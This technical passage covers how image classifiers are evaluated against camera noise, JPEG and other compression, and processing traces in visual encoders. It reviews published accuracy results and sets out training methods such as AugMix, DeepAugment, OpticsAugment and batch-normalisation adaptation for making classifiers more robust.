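Simple added noise is enough for comparing a network with published ImageNet-C scores, finding a network that is unusually sensitive to grain, or checking that a software update hasn't made a classifier worse. It is quick and repeatable, and it needs no camera data. It may also be adequate for an industrial camera that outputs nearly raw readings, if the noise follows the camera's own *a* and *b*.

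If only the finished pictures are available, an easy improvement is to undo the tone curve, add Poisson-Gaussian noise in linear light and reapply the curve. This makes the noise depend realistically on brightness, but doesn't reproduce the blotches or the smoothing. Undoing the curve also can't recover the original light levels exactly, because the true curve is usually unknown and the detail in clipped highlights is lost.

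RAW simulation is worth the trouble when the result will decide something about a camera, such as its sensor, its highest ISO setting or the strength of its denoiser. It is also the better choice for predicting accuracy in poor light, especially if the categories differ in fine texture. The procedure is as follows:

1. Measure the noise at each ISO setting from grey-card pictures and dark frames, and check that the RAW files haven't already been through a smoothing step.
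2. Start from clean, labelled RAW pictures. If there are none, convert large, high-quality photographs back to approximate RAW data.
3. Scale the picture down to the photon count expected in the chosen light, draw the shot noise, add the read noise, and apply the sensor's clipping and rounding.
4. Run the result through the camera's actual ISP, then resize and compress it as the real system does.
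5. Run the clean RAW picture through the same steps, so that the difference in accuracy comes from the noise and not from the processing.

In this test, the ISP has to adjust to the ISO setting as it would in the camera. Many ISPs smooth more at high ISO, so a denoiser kept at its daylight setting would leave too much grain and texture. Running the test with the denoiser off is also useful, since a classifier may do better with some grain than with missing detail.

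The report should give the ISO setting and photon count for each result, because a camera engineer can't interpret a label like "severity 3". Before trusting the figures, the tester should photograph a few plain surfaces at the same settings and compare the strength and blotchiness of the noise with those of the simulated noise. Photographs of real objects at several ISO settings are a stronger check, because they include any effects the simulation left out.

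## Testing against JPEG and other compression

After the ISP produces the final picture, the camera or an app usually saves it as a JPEG. JPEG stores colour and fine detail least precisely because people notice errors there less than errors in broad areas of brightness, but a classifier may need the detail that is lost.

### How JPEG discards detail

The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. Brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, and the colour values measure how far blue and red depart from it. The next step is chroma subsampling. The common 4:2:0 setting keeps only one pair of colour values for each square of four pixels, which halves the data from twelve numbers to six, while the 4:4:4 setting keeps the colour values for every pixel.

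The encoder then cuts the brightness and colour values into blocks of 8 by 8 and applies a cosine transform to each block. The transform describes a block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard:

$$S_{vu}=\tfrac14\,C_uC_v\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}s_{yx}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here *s* is the value in column *x* and row *y*, after subtracting 128 to centre the range on zero. The coefficient *S* is the amount of the pattern with *u* half-waves across and *v* half-waves down. *C* is 1/√2 for an index of zero and 1 otherwise.

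Up to this point the transform has lost almost nothing. The main loss comes from quantisation, in which the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds to a whole number. The decoder multiplies by the step again but can't undo the rounding. CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992), the text of the JPEG standard, sets no default steps and leaves the choice to each application. Many encoders start from the same two tables, which also appear in BasicSR, a software library for image restoration. The brightness steps run from 10 for some coarse patterns to 121 for a fine one, and most of the colour steps are 99. The quality setting *q* multiplies all of them by

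$$k(q)=\begin{cases}50/q & q<50\\[2pt] 2-q/50 & q\ge 50\end{cases}$$

For example, a block might have a coefficient of 23 for the pattern with two half-waves in each direction, which has a base step of 16.

| Quality | Step | 23 divided by the step | Stored number | Restored coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 1.44 | 1 | 16 |
| 25 | 32 | 0.72 | 1 | 32 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

In the original block, this pattern makes pixels up to 5 levels lighter or darker on a 0–255 scale. Compression at quality 50 reduces this to about 3 levels, quality 25 increases it to about 7, and quality 10 removes the pattern.

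Finally, the encoder lists the stored numbers from coarse to fine patterns, records long runs of zeros compactly and gives the most common values the shortest codes. This step loses no information. It saves so much space mainly because quantisation has already turned most of the fine coefficients into zeros.

Those zeros are also why texture disappears. Fur and grass consist largely of weak, fine patterns, which JPEG rounds to zero first. In an example from *DeepN-JPEG* (2018), removing the six highest-frequency components changed a network's label for a bird from junco to robin. The network had been only 19% confident in "junco", so the label was easy to change.

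Blocking is the visible grid of squares in a heavily compressed picture. It appears because the encoder rounds each block's coefficients separately, according to NVIDIA's documentation for a tool that adds JPEG artefacts to pictures. A block's average brightness is its first coefficient divided by 8. At quality 10, that coefficient is rounded to a multiple of 80, so the average can only change in jumps of 10 levels, and a smooth evening sky turns into flat tiles. Ringing is a ripple beside a sharp edge. The encoder represents the edge as a sum of waves that cancel out on either side of it, and rounding alters some of these waves so that they no longer cancel.

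### The quality settings in ImageNet-C

The adapted ImageNet-C code in YAMLE contains these JPEG settings:

| Severity | Quality, full-size pictures | Quality, 64 pixels | Quality, 32 pixels or fewer | Smallest coefficient kept at base step 16, full-size (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 65 | 80 | 16 |
| 2 | 18 | 58 | 65 | 22 |
| 3 | 15 | 50 | 58 | 27 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 5 | 7 | 25 | 40 | 57 |

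Small pictures get milder settings, presumably because an 8-pixel block spans a quarter of the width of a 32-pixel picture but only a twenty-eighth of the width of a 224-pixel one. The coefficient of 23 from the example remains nonzero only at severities 1 and 2.

Ordinary photographs use much higher quality settings than these. Most ImageNet training pictures match quality 96, and libjpeg, the most widely used JPEG software, defaults to 75. Even "mild" compression in ImageNet-C uses quantization steps four times as large as those at that default. The benchmark therefore tests heavily compressed pictures and gives almost no information about qualities from 50 to 95, where most photographs lie.

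### Accuracy at each quality

Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*, covered that range. They compressed the ImageNet validation pictures at nine qualities from 10 to 90 and ran nine pretrained networks on them. These are the accuracies of seven of the networks without any retraining:

| Network | Original | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
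|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B3 | 84.0% | 83.8% | 83.1% | 82.7% | 82.0% | 81.1% | 77.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.2% | 77.6% | 76.4% | 74.8% | 68.8% |
| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 77.3% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.0% | 74.4% | 73.2% | 71.2% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.4% | 73.5% | 72.8% | 72.0% | 70.5% | 68.1% | 59.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.7% | 70.9% | 70.2% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 65.6% | 57.2% |
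| ResNet-18 | 68.8% | 68.9% | 68.6% | 68.1% | 67.1% | 65.3% | 57.6% |

The average loss over all nine networks is 0.5 points at quality 70, 1.1 at quality 50, 2.3 at 30, 4.0 at 20 and 10.7 at 10. Well over half of the loss occurs between quality 20 and 10. Dodge and Karam found a similar threshold in 2016 with older networks.

The networks also differ in how much accuracy they lose. At quality 10, VGG-19 loses 14.2 points and EfficientNet B3 only 6.7. VGG-19 leads ResNet-18 by 4.6 points on the original pictures but by only 1.7 at quality 10. In one example from Ehrlich and colleagues, MobileNetV2 labelled a Pembroke corgi as a Norwich terrier at quality 10. A map of the image regions that most influenced the answer still highlighted the right area, which suggests that the network had located the dog but lost the details that identify its breed.

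*Deep Selector-JPEG* (2023) reports that classification accuracy drops by roughly 8 to 10% at JPEG quality 10, even when people might find the picture acceptable. It also describes a program that chooses the lowest workable quality for each picture and can keep the original accuracy with smaller files. This is possible because some pictures tolerate much more compression than others. An average over the whole test set hides this variation.

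Compression can harm other tasks far more than classification. In tests by Ehrlich and colleagues, compression at quality 10 lowered the object detector Faster R-CNN's result on the usual detection score from 35.4 to 20.4, a loss of about 42%, while ResNet-50 lost 16% of its classification accuracy. The accuracy of a program for recognising computer-generated pictures fell from almost 100% to 54%, close to guessing. Such programs may depend on faint patterns that compression erases.

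All these networks date from 2020 or earlier, and comparable curves for current classifiers are harder to find. The small accuracy losses from JPEG that Saxena and colleagues found in vision-language models are not a substitute, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than choosing among 1,000 categories. Anyone selecting a current classifier can measure its curve with ten passes through a labelled test set, one for each JPEG quality and one for the original images.

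### Why the size of the picture matters

ResNet-50's results in the two tests seem to contradict each other. Ehrlich and colleagues measured 63.4% accuracy at quality 10. Four of ImageNet-C's five JPEG settings are at quality 10 or better and the fifth is at quality 7, yet ResNet-50 averages only about 53% across them. If its accuracy at the first four settings matched Ehrlich and colleagues' results, it would average about 54% even if it misclassified every image at quality 7.

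The likely explanation is the order of the steps. Ehrlich and colleagues compressed each picture at its original size, then shrank and cropped it for the network. They chose this order because, in their view, the reverse causes an unrealistically large loss of quality. ImageNet-C compresses the picture after reducing it to 224 pixels, and saving the file adds a second, light compression. Shrinking a picture after compression hides part of the damage, just as it reduces noise.

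Shrinking a JPEG removes more of the compression damage when the original photograph is larger. When a program shrinks an average ImageNet picture so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, each 8-pixel block ends up about 5 pixels wide. In a 12-megapixel phone photograph, a block ends up only 0.7 pixels wide. At that size, ripples and errors in fine texture mostly average out, leaving mainly the error in each block's overall brightness and colour. A quality setting therefore doesn't describe the damage unless the tester also gives the image's size when it was compressed.

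### Saving twice, decoding and resizing

The effect of repeated compression depends on the earlier quality settings as well as the last one. If a program saves a picture again with the same steps and the same block grid, the coefficients are already whole multiples of the steps, so little changes apart from small errors in rounding the pixels. Different steps do more harm. Saving the coefficient of 23 at quality 60, where its step is 13, turns it into 26. Saving the result at quality 50 turns it into 32, whereas going straight to quality 50 would have given 16.

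Cropping between the saves moves the block grid, so the old block edges fall inside the new blocks, where the encoder treats them as detail. According to Ehrlich and colleagues' review of earlier work, Mandelli and colleagues tested networks on such misaligned grids and at several JPEG qualities. All the networks did worse on low-quality pictures, but performance dropped less on ordinary recognition than on forensic tasks, such as identifying the camera model.

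The same JPEG file can produce different pixels in two programs. The JPEG conformance rules limit a decoder's error in the cosine coefficients but not in the finished pixels. Some decoders fill in missing colour values by copying each value to four pixels, while others blend it with its neighbours, a difference that mostly affects coloured edges. Some resizing routines average all the pixels that a new pixel covers, while others sample only a few, which leaves more of the block edges and noise.

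A developer who trains a classifier with one software library and runs it on a phone with another should send the same files through both and count the images whose predicted label changes. Comparing only the two accuracies can miss these changes, because new errors and new correct answers can cancel out.

### Newer formats

JPEG2000, which Dodge and Karam tested alongside JPEG, uses wavelets that extend over larger areas than JPEG's 8-by-8 blocks, and at high compression it tends to blur the picture instead of breaking it into squares. HEIC, the default on recent iPhones, and WebP still work in blocks, but they predict each block from its neighbours and smooth the boundaries afterwards. A network's accuracy under JPEG blocking is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on HEIC or WebP, and there are far fewer published classification results for these formats than for JPEG.

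Learned codecs replace the cosine transform with two neural networks, one that turns the picture into a compact code and one that rebuilds the picture from that code. Some fill in plausible texture where the code has too little information, so a rebuilt picture of a dog may show sharp fur that belongs to a different breed. The tester therefore needs people to check a sample of the rebuilt pictures to see whether the labels still fit.

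Quality numbers aren't comparable between formats, and even two JPEG programs can use different quantization tables for the same number. It is fairer to compare formats at the same file size, measured in bits per pixel. A 3-megabyte file of a 12-megapixel photograph has 2 bits per pixel. The tester can compress the same originals to, say, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 bits per pixel in each format and plot accuracy against size.

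### Traces of processing in 47 encoders

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that compression at quality 75 or above can change a network's predictions considerably, depending on which other images are compressed the same way. Testers tend to treat such mild compression as harmless because it lowers a standard network's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

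Ramos and colleagues studied 47 encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Twenty-four were trained to match pictures with text (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP), eleven were trained on ImageNet labels, and twelve were trained on pictures without labels (DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3). The researchers left the encoders unchanged and recompressed pictures at JPEG quality 75, 85 or 95, with or without chroma subsampling. They then trained a linear classifier, which only weights and sums the numbers in an embedding, to identify which of the six settings each picture had.

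On ImageNet, vision-language encoders were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, and they did equally well at detecting sharpening and resizing. Encoders trained without labels generally did worst. The hardest task was to recognise which of four interpolation methods had been used to resize a picture, but the best encoders still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing.

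An embedding that contains such a trace can still give the right label. To find out whether the trace interferes, Ramos and colleagues classified each ImageNet test picture by the ten training pictures with the most similar embeddings. They varied which of the training pictures had the same processing as the test picture:

| Training pictures with the correct label | Training pictures with other labels | Accuracy |
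|---|---|---|
| Same processing as the test picture | Same | Baseline |
| Different | Different | Typically slightly lower |
| Random | Random | Typically slightly lower |
| Same | Different | Higher in sensitive encoders |
| Different | Same | Lower in sensitive encoders |

A chart shows the accuracies without exact values. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made no significant difference. The vision-language encoders were the most sensitive, followed by some of the networks trained on labels, mainly ConvNeXt. The encoders trained without labels were the least sensitive.

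For example, suppose a test picture of a husky has a similarity of 0.70 to other huskies and 0.66 to malamutes, and sharing a JPEG setting adds 0.05. If every picture has the same setting, the test picture is more similar to the huskies, by 0.75 to 0.71. If only the malamutes share its setting, it is more similar to the malamutes, by 0.71 to 0.70, although nobody looking at the pictures would notice the difference in compression.

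Ramos and colleagues call the last two arrangements extreme because they built a separate training set for each test picture. Choosing labels by nearest neighbours also lets the trace directly influence the result. A trained final layer could learn to ignore the trace if the compression settings in its training data are unrelated to the labels.

The cause isn't settled. Encoders that learn without labels usually train on heavily altered images, which may teach them to ignore processing. When Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style network with random colour changes and blurring, its embeddings contained much less information about processing, and processing affected its labels much less. Yet SigLIP shows weaker JPEG traces than some other vision-language encoders, even though its training doesn't use heavy alterations.

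### Traces of the camera

The embeddings also contain information about the camera. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their camera settings. They masked the central 95% of each photograph so that the encoders could no longer recognise its subject, then trained linear classifiers to predict the camera's manufacturer from the embeddings. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be 11% accurate. Accuracy exceeded 20% with every vision-language encoder and 30% with some.

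The revised version of the paper uses this procedure, which gives all encoders the same resize and crop sizes and hides the centre after cropping. The ICCV 2025 version did not, and its 90% mask corresponds to a 95% mask in the revised version, so manufacturer results from the two versions shouldn't be mixed.

Another test, with no part of the pictures hidden, measured how many of a picture's ten most similar pictures came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. The share was 70.0% for CLIP, 59.0% for SigLIP, 54.1% for DINOv2 and 53.1% for a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. Some of this could be due to subject matter, because people photograph different things with phones than with larger cameras. The low figures for DINOv2 and the ViT on the same collection suggest that subject matter isn't the whole explanation.

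Ramos and colleagues controlled for subject matter by photographing 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with another digital camera, usually an older one. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the photograph of the same subject taken with the other camera type. Some encoders were almost perfect when the wrong candidates also came from the other camera type, but these encoders could drop below 85% when the wrong candidates came from the same camera type as the query.

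### When compression goes with the label

Suppose a delivery company trains a classifier to separate damaged parcels from intact ones. Drivers send photos of damaged parcels through a messaging app that saves them at JPEG quality 75, while a warehouse camera saves photos of intact parcels at quality 95. The classifier can partly rely on the difference in compression to tell the two apart. The invented results below show what different tests would find, assuming the tester has high-quality originals of both kinds of parcel.

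| Compression of the test pictures | Damaged, correct | Intact, correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected (damaged 75, intact 95) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All at 75 | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| All at 95 | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Swapped (damaged 95, intact 75) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The ordinary test misses the problem because its pictures have the same link between compression and label as the training pictures. Compressing everything to quality 75 lowers the average by five points, which looks like damage from lost detail. A uniform corruption test can't separate the effect of lost detail from that of the link, and ImageNet-C doesn't cover this range because its mildest JPEG setting is quality 25. The swapped test reveals the link because the loss doubles even though the pictures are no more compressed overall than before.

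The swap only works with lightly compressed originals. Resaving a quality-75 picture at quality 95 doesn't restore the lost detail, and traces of the earlier compression remain. If the company has no such originals, it will have to photograph some parcels of both kinds with the same camera.

A quicker check is to look for the link in the training data. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that JPEG files don't record the quality number but do, under the standard, include the quantisation tables, from which a program can usually work out the setting of the last save. Listing these settings by label takes a few minutes and would expose the parcel problem. This check won't find earlier compression in images that were later re-saved or converted to another format.

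Ramos and colleagues cite work by Grommelt and colleagues on datasets for detecting computer-generated images, where differences in JPEG compression led to misleading test results.

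## Making a network more robust by training and by adaptation

An engineer whose camera blurs its pictures can blur some of the training photographs in the same way, keep their labels and train the classifier a little longer. This usually works well for the chosen blur but is less reliable if the camera turns out to produce a different blur, or noise.

### Training on the expected corruption

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, tested both cases. They took a VGG-16 network trained on mostly sharp ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it, continuing its training from the existing weights. Three passes through the training set were enough. They trained each copy of the network on a different mixture of sharp and blurred pictures. They simulated defocus with disks with a radius of 4 or 8 pixels, camera shake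 with random curved paths, and sideways motion with a horizontal line 8 pixels long. The table gives top-5 accuracy.

| Test pictures | Original network | Sharp + disk 4 | Sharp + disk 8 | Disk 8 only | Sharp + camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 91.4% | 91.0% | 16.1% | 90.6% |
| Disk 4 | 81.5% | 89.8% | 85.4% | 67.0% | 87.8% |
| Disk 8 | 61.0% | 66.9% | 87.9% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
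| Camera shake | 69.0% | 73.2% | 79.6% | 60.5% | 88.8% |
| Sideways motion | 83.3% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 28.0% | 88.5% |

Blurring with the larger disk lowered the original network's accuracy by 30 points, and fine-tuning on sharp pictures and pictures blurred with that disk recovered 27 of them. The blurred pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to name the objects, but the original network had not learned to use it.

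In this study, training on camera shake helped with every blur in the table, while training on disks helped with camera shake but slightly lowered accuracy on sideways motion. A likely reason is that the random paths of camera shake come in many shapes and directions, while a disk blurs equally in all directions. These mixed results only partly support Hendrycks and Dietterich, who later cited the study as evidence that training on one blur doesn't prepare a network for others.

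The "disk 8 only" column shows why the training set should keep some clean pictures. Without them, the network gained half a point on the large disk but lost 75 points on sharp photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues found much poorer transfer. They trained networks similar to ResNet-50 from scratch on one distortion at a time, drawing its strength at random from the levels used in the test. These networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on but did very badly on others. For example, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed on uniform noise. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that robustness to blur transfers more easily than robustness to noise. Vasiljevic and colleagues started from a trained network and always tested related blurs, while Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch and tested very different distortions.

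### Training with noise

In 2020 Rusak and colleagues showed that training with Gaussian noise can help much more widely if it is well tuned. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with noise added to half of the images in each batch. The best standard deviation was 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is stronger than the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (0.38).

Training with Gaussian noise raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from about 39% to about 49% and lowered clean accuracy by only about 0.2 points. Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so this training breaks the benchmark's rule against training on them. Rusak and colleagues therefore also reported the average for the twelve non-noise corruptions. It rose from about 42% to 47%, roughly half the overall gain.

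In an earlier attempt to train with noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for five epochs (passes through the training set) with stability training, which rewards a network for giving the same answer to a clean picture and a noisy copy. Every setting they tried made mCE worse. Their strongest noise was uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.058, which is weaker than even the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Weak noise is a plausible explanation for the failure, but not a proven one, because the training objectives also differed.

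### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues proposed in 2019 that noise training helps against some corruptions and harms against others because corruptions affect different spatial frequencies. As in JPEG, broad wave patterns make up the sky and the outline of a dog, and fine ones make up its fur. In natural photographs the broad patterns are much stronger. Pixel noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it obscures the fine patterns first. A network trained on noisy pictures learns to rely on the broad patterns, which makes it more vulnerable to corruptions that alter them.

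Lowering the contrast is such a corruption. If *m* is the average brightness and *k* is the share of contrast that remains, the change to the picture is

$$c(x)-x=\big[m+k(x-m)\big]-x=(k-1)(x-m)$$

The change is a scaled copy of the picture, so most of it is in the broad patterns. Fog also adds broad, smooth variations in brightness.

Yin and colleagues tested the idea mainly on CIFAR-10. They added one wave pattern at a time to the test images and measured the error at each frequency. An ordinarily trained network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training (training on small, deliberately harmful changes) reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased some at low ones. Both methods improved accuracy under noise and many blurs but lowered it under fog and contrast changes. At the most severe contrast setting, adversarial training lowered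 accuracy from about 86% to 55%.

Yin and colleagues trained with low-frequency random noise whose frequencies matched those of the fog corruption. Accuracy on fog got worse, although the account predicts that it should improve. Fog also reduces contrast and has a spatial structure that random noise lacks, so the two can have the same mix of frequencies and still look very different.

Training with lens blur also tests the frequency account, because it too should teach a network to rely less on fine detail. Müller and colleagues (2023) found that it raised a ResNeXt-50's accuracy under Gaussian noise by 8.3 points on average, as the account predicts. But accuracy under fog and contrast changes also rose, by 5.7 and 4.5 points. A ResNet-101 with the same training gained only 0.7 points under Gaussian noise, although it handled noise much better to begin with. The account is useful as a warning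 that noise training can have side effects, but it doesn't reliably predict what they will be.

### AugMix and DeepAugment

Training on a wide variety of image changes is one response to these trade-offs. AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020, alters each picture with simple operations such as rotating, shearing and posterising (reducing the number of brightness levels). It leaves out operations that overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions, such as changes to brightness and contrast.

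The program usually makes three altered copies of a photograph, each with a random chain of one to three operations. It averages these copies with random weights and then blends the result with the original:

$$\tilde x = m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,A_i(x)$$

Here *A*ᵢ is a chain of operations, the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, and *m* is a random number between 0 and 1. Blending keeps the picture recognisable even when one chain distorts it badly.

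AugMix also adds a term to the training objective. The network labels the original and two different AugMix versions, which gives three sets of probabilities, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, with the average *M*. Training then minimises the usual classification error on the original plus a multiple of

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_3\|M)\big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The term is zero if the network gives all three versions the same probabilities.

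DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2021, damages a network built to reproduce or enlarge pictures, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or flipping their signs, and then passes photographs through it. The output still shows the object, but with odd textures, colours or smears that would be hard to describe with a formula.

The table compares ResNet-50 networks. Stylised training adds copies of the photographs repainted in the styles of different artworks, which makes texture a less reliable clue. Hendrycks and Dietterich give the mCE for standard and stylised training, and the 2021 DeepAugment paper gives the rest.

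| Training | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 76.7 |
| Stylised images | 25.4% | 69.3 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 68.3 |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 |

An mCE of 53.6 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 58%, compared with 39% for standard training. The two methods work better together than either does alone, which suggests that the network learns partly different things from each.

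The original AugMix paper gives an mCE of 68.4 for AugMix and 80.6 for standard training, both worse than in the table. The improvement is similar, at about 12 points in the original paper and 11 in the table. Subtracting the table's later AugMix score from the original paper's standard score would give an improvement of 15 points, which neither paper found.

DINOv3 and the other very large networks score much better, but their results don't isolate the effect of augmentation. A 2025 comparison on lens blur, which keeps the architecture fixed, is more useful evidence for a network small enough to run in a camera.

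### OpticsAugment

OpticsAugment is a training method by Müller and colleagues that uses the blur kernels from OpticsBench. For each training picture *x*, the program does the following:

1. Pick an optical kernel *h* at random, such as coma or astigmatism, with every kernel equally likely.
2. Blur the red, green and blue channels separately, each with its own part of the kernel.
3. Draw a random number *p* from a beta distribution. At the setting used in the experiments, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
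4. Blend the sharp and blurred pictures: $x'=(1-p)\,x+p\,(h*x)$.
5. Rescale the pixel values to the data set's usual mean and spread. Without this step the training doesn't converge.

Because of the blending, few training pictures are as blurred as the test pictures. A fine pattern that the kernel alone would erase keeps a share 1 − *p* of its contrast, or half of it at *p* = 0.5. The picture then looks more like it has a soft glow than like it is out of focus.

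In the 2023 experiments, Müller and colleagues trained five networks on ImageNet-100 with and without OpticsAugment at severity 3. They used no other augmentation and kept all other settings the same. The corruption averages below are calculated from their detailed results. The OpticsBench average includes ImageNet-C's disk blur, and the common-corruption average covers the fifteen test corruptions and the four spare ones.

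| Network | Clean accuracy | OpticsBench | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.4% → 75.6% | 28.4% → 50.1% | 37.8% → 44.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.2% → 80.2% | 32.6% → 52.3% | 41.5% → 48.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 82.6% → 80.6% | 41.8% → 57.2% | 48.0% → 51.6% |
| MobileNet v3 large | 76.2% → 76.6% | 28.9% → 39.3% | 38.4% → 42.4% |
| EfficientNet b0 | 78.0% → 78.2% | 32.3% → 42.4% | 39.5% → 44.6% |

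ResNeXt-50 gained the most on OpticsBench, 21.7 points, and gained 6.8 points on common corruptions. The mean gain on OpticsBench was about 15.5 points, although the paper's summary gives 18%. The two smallest networks gained only about 10 points, perhaps because they have less capacity to learn both blurred and sharp objects.

These gains come from testing on kernels like those used in training, so they apply when the engineer has guessed the blur correctly. The ResNeXt-50's accuracy rose by 16.7 points on the disk, which wasn't among the training kernels, and by 23.0 on the four optical blurs.

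Among the other common corruptions, the ResNeXt-50 gained an average of 11.2 points on motion blur, 8.0 on shot noise, 6.6 on pixelation and 2.1 on JPEG compression. According to the paper's text, OpticsAugment doesn't compensate for JPEG compression and contrast changes, but the detailed results show small gains on both at every severity. The ResNeXt-50 lost 2.8 points on brightness changes and 2.6 on saturation changes. The DenseNet-161 improved on both, so these losses aren't a general effect of blur training.

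Müller and colleagues also combined OpticsAugment with AugMix. Applying one directly after the other damaged the images too much for training to work, so they controlled how often they applied each method. The combination raised the EfficientNet's accuracy on common corruptions by another 3.4 points and the MobileNet's by 1.2. Almost half of the EfficientNet's improvement came from the four types of noise, but its accuracy under severe pixelation fell by 5 to 6 points.

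The paper reports that adding AugMix reduced accuracy on OpticsBench. Its detailed figures are for a version of the test with stronger colour fringes, where the effect was small. The EfficientNet lost 0.5 points on average, with gains under mild blur and losses under stronger blur. The MobileNet stayed about the same.

In 2025, Müller and colleagues tested the method on the full ImageNet with a ResNet-50:

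| ResNet-50 training | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | OpticsBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 54.6% | 29.8% | 15.6% | 33.2% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 60.3% | 40.1% | 21.3% | 40.8% |
| OpticsAugment | 74.2% | 59.5% | 42.3% | 22.1% | 41.7% |

OpticsAugment is less than one point ahead of AugMix on average, and behind it on clean pictures and at the mildest blur. Its lead is much smaller than on ImageNet-100, where a ResNeXt-50 trained with OpticsAugment beat one trained with AugMix by 11.6 points. The comparison isn't quite even, because the OpticsAugment network was trained with a simple 90-epoch recipe, while the AugMix network was a strong ready-made one. Müller and colleagues expect a longer recipe to improve their result.

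The DeepAugment network in the same study reached 49.3% on OpticsBench without training on these kernels. An engineer should therefore try a good general method before building a specific one, then check whether adding the lens's own blur improves it.

### Cleaning the picture first

Hendrycks and Dietterich tried denoising pictures before classifying them, and mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. They used non-local means, which averages similar patches from different parts of a picture. The program estimated the noise in each picture and adjusted the smoothing to match, so clean pictures should have passed through almost unchanged. Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute the worse result to the denoiser removing fine detail from pictures that had no noise, which caused more harm on the other corruptions than the benefit on noise could offset.

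Vasiljevic and colleagues found that fine-tuning a network on a mix of sharp and blurred pictures gave better results than deblurring the pictures for the original network, even when the deblurring program was given the exact blur kernel. A restored photograph can look better to a person and still contain ripples or smooth patches that were absent from the classifier's training images.

Contrast equalisation did better. Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) divides a picture into tiles and spreads out the brightness values in each one, with a limit that stops it from amplifying noise too much. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for five epochs on pictures processed with CLAHE. The mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5 and the clean error from 23.87% to 23.55%. They didn't fine-tune a second network for five epochs without CLAHE, so some of this small gain could come from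 the additional training.

A restoration program may work better if its training takes the classifier into account. Ehrlich and colleagues trained a network to remove JPEG artefacts so that a classifier would respond to the restored picture as it does to the uncompressed original. The method needs no labels and leaves the classifier unchanged, which is useful when the classifier can't be retrained.

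### Adapting to the pictures as they arrive

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network to the pictures it receives in use, without their labels. Its simplest form concerns batch normalisation, a step in many networks that keeps the values inside them in a steady range. For a value *z*, the step computes

$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that value over many pictures, γ and β are numbers learned in training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An ordinary network stores μ and σ² from its training pictures. Noise or blur changes the true mean and variance, so the stored ones no longer match them, and the error passes to later layers.

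In 2020, Schneider and colleagues re-estimated the network's batch normalization statistics from the corrupted pictures. This lowered a standard ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2, a larger improvement than AugMix achieves, without changing any of the learned weights. The method also helped a ResNet-50 already trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, lowering its mCE from 53.6 to 45.4.

A small batch gives an unreliable estimate of the mean and variance, so Schneider and colleagues blended the new values with the stored ones:

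$$\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{stored}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

The number of new pictures is *n*, and *N* sets the weight given to the stored values. With *N* = 16 and a batch of 48, the new pictures contribute 75% of the result. The same formula applies to the variance. With this blending, even a single picture gave some improvement.

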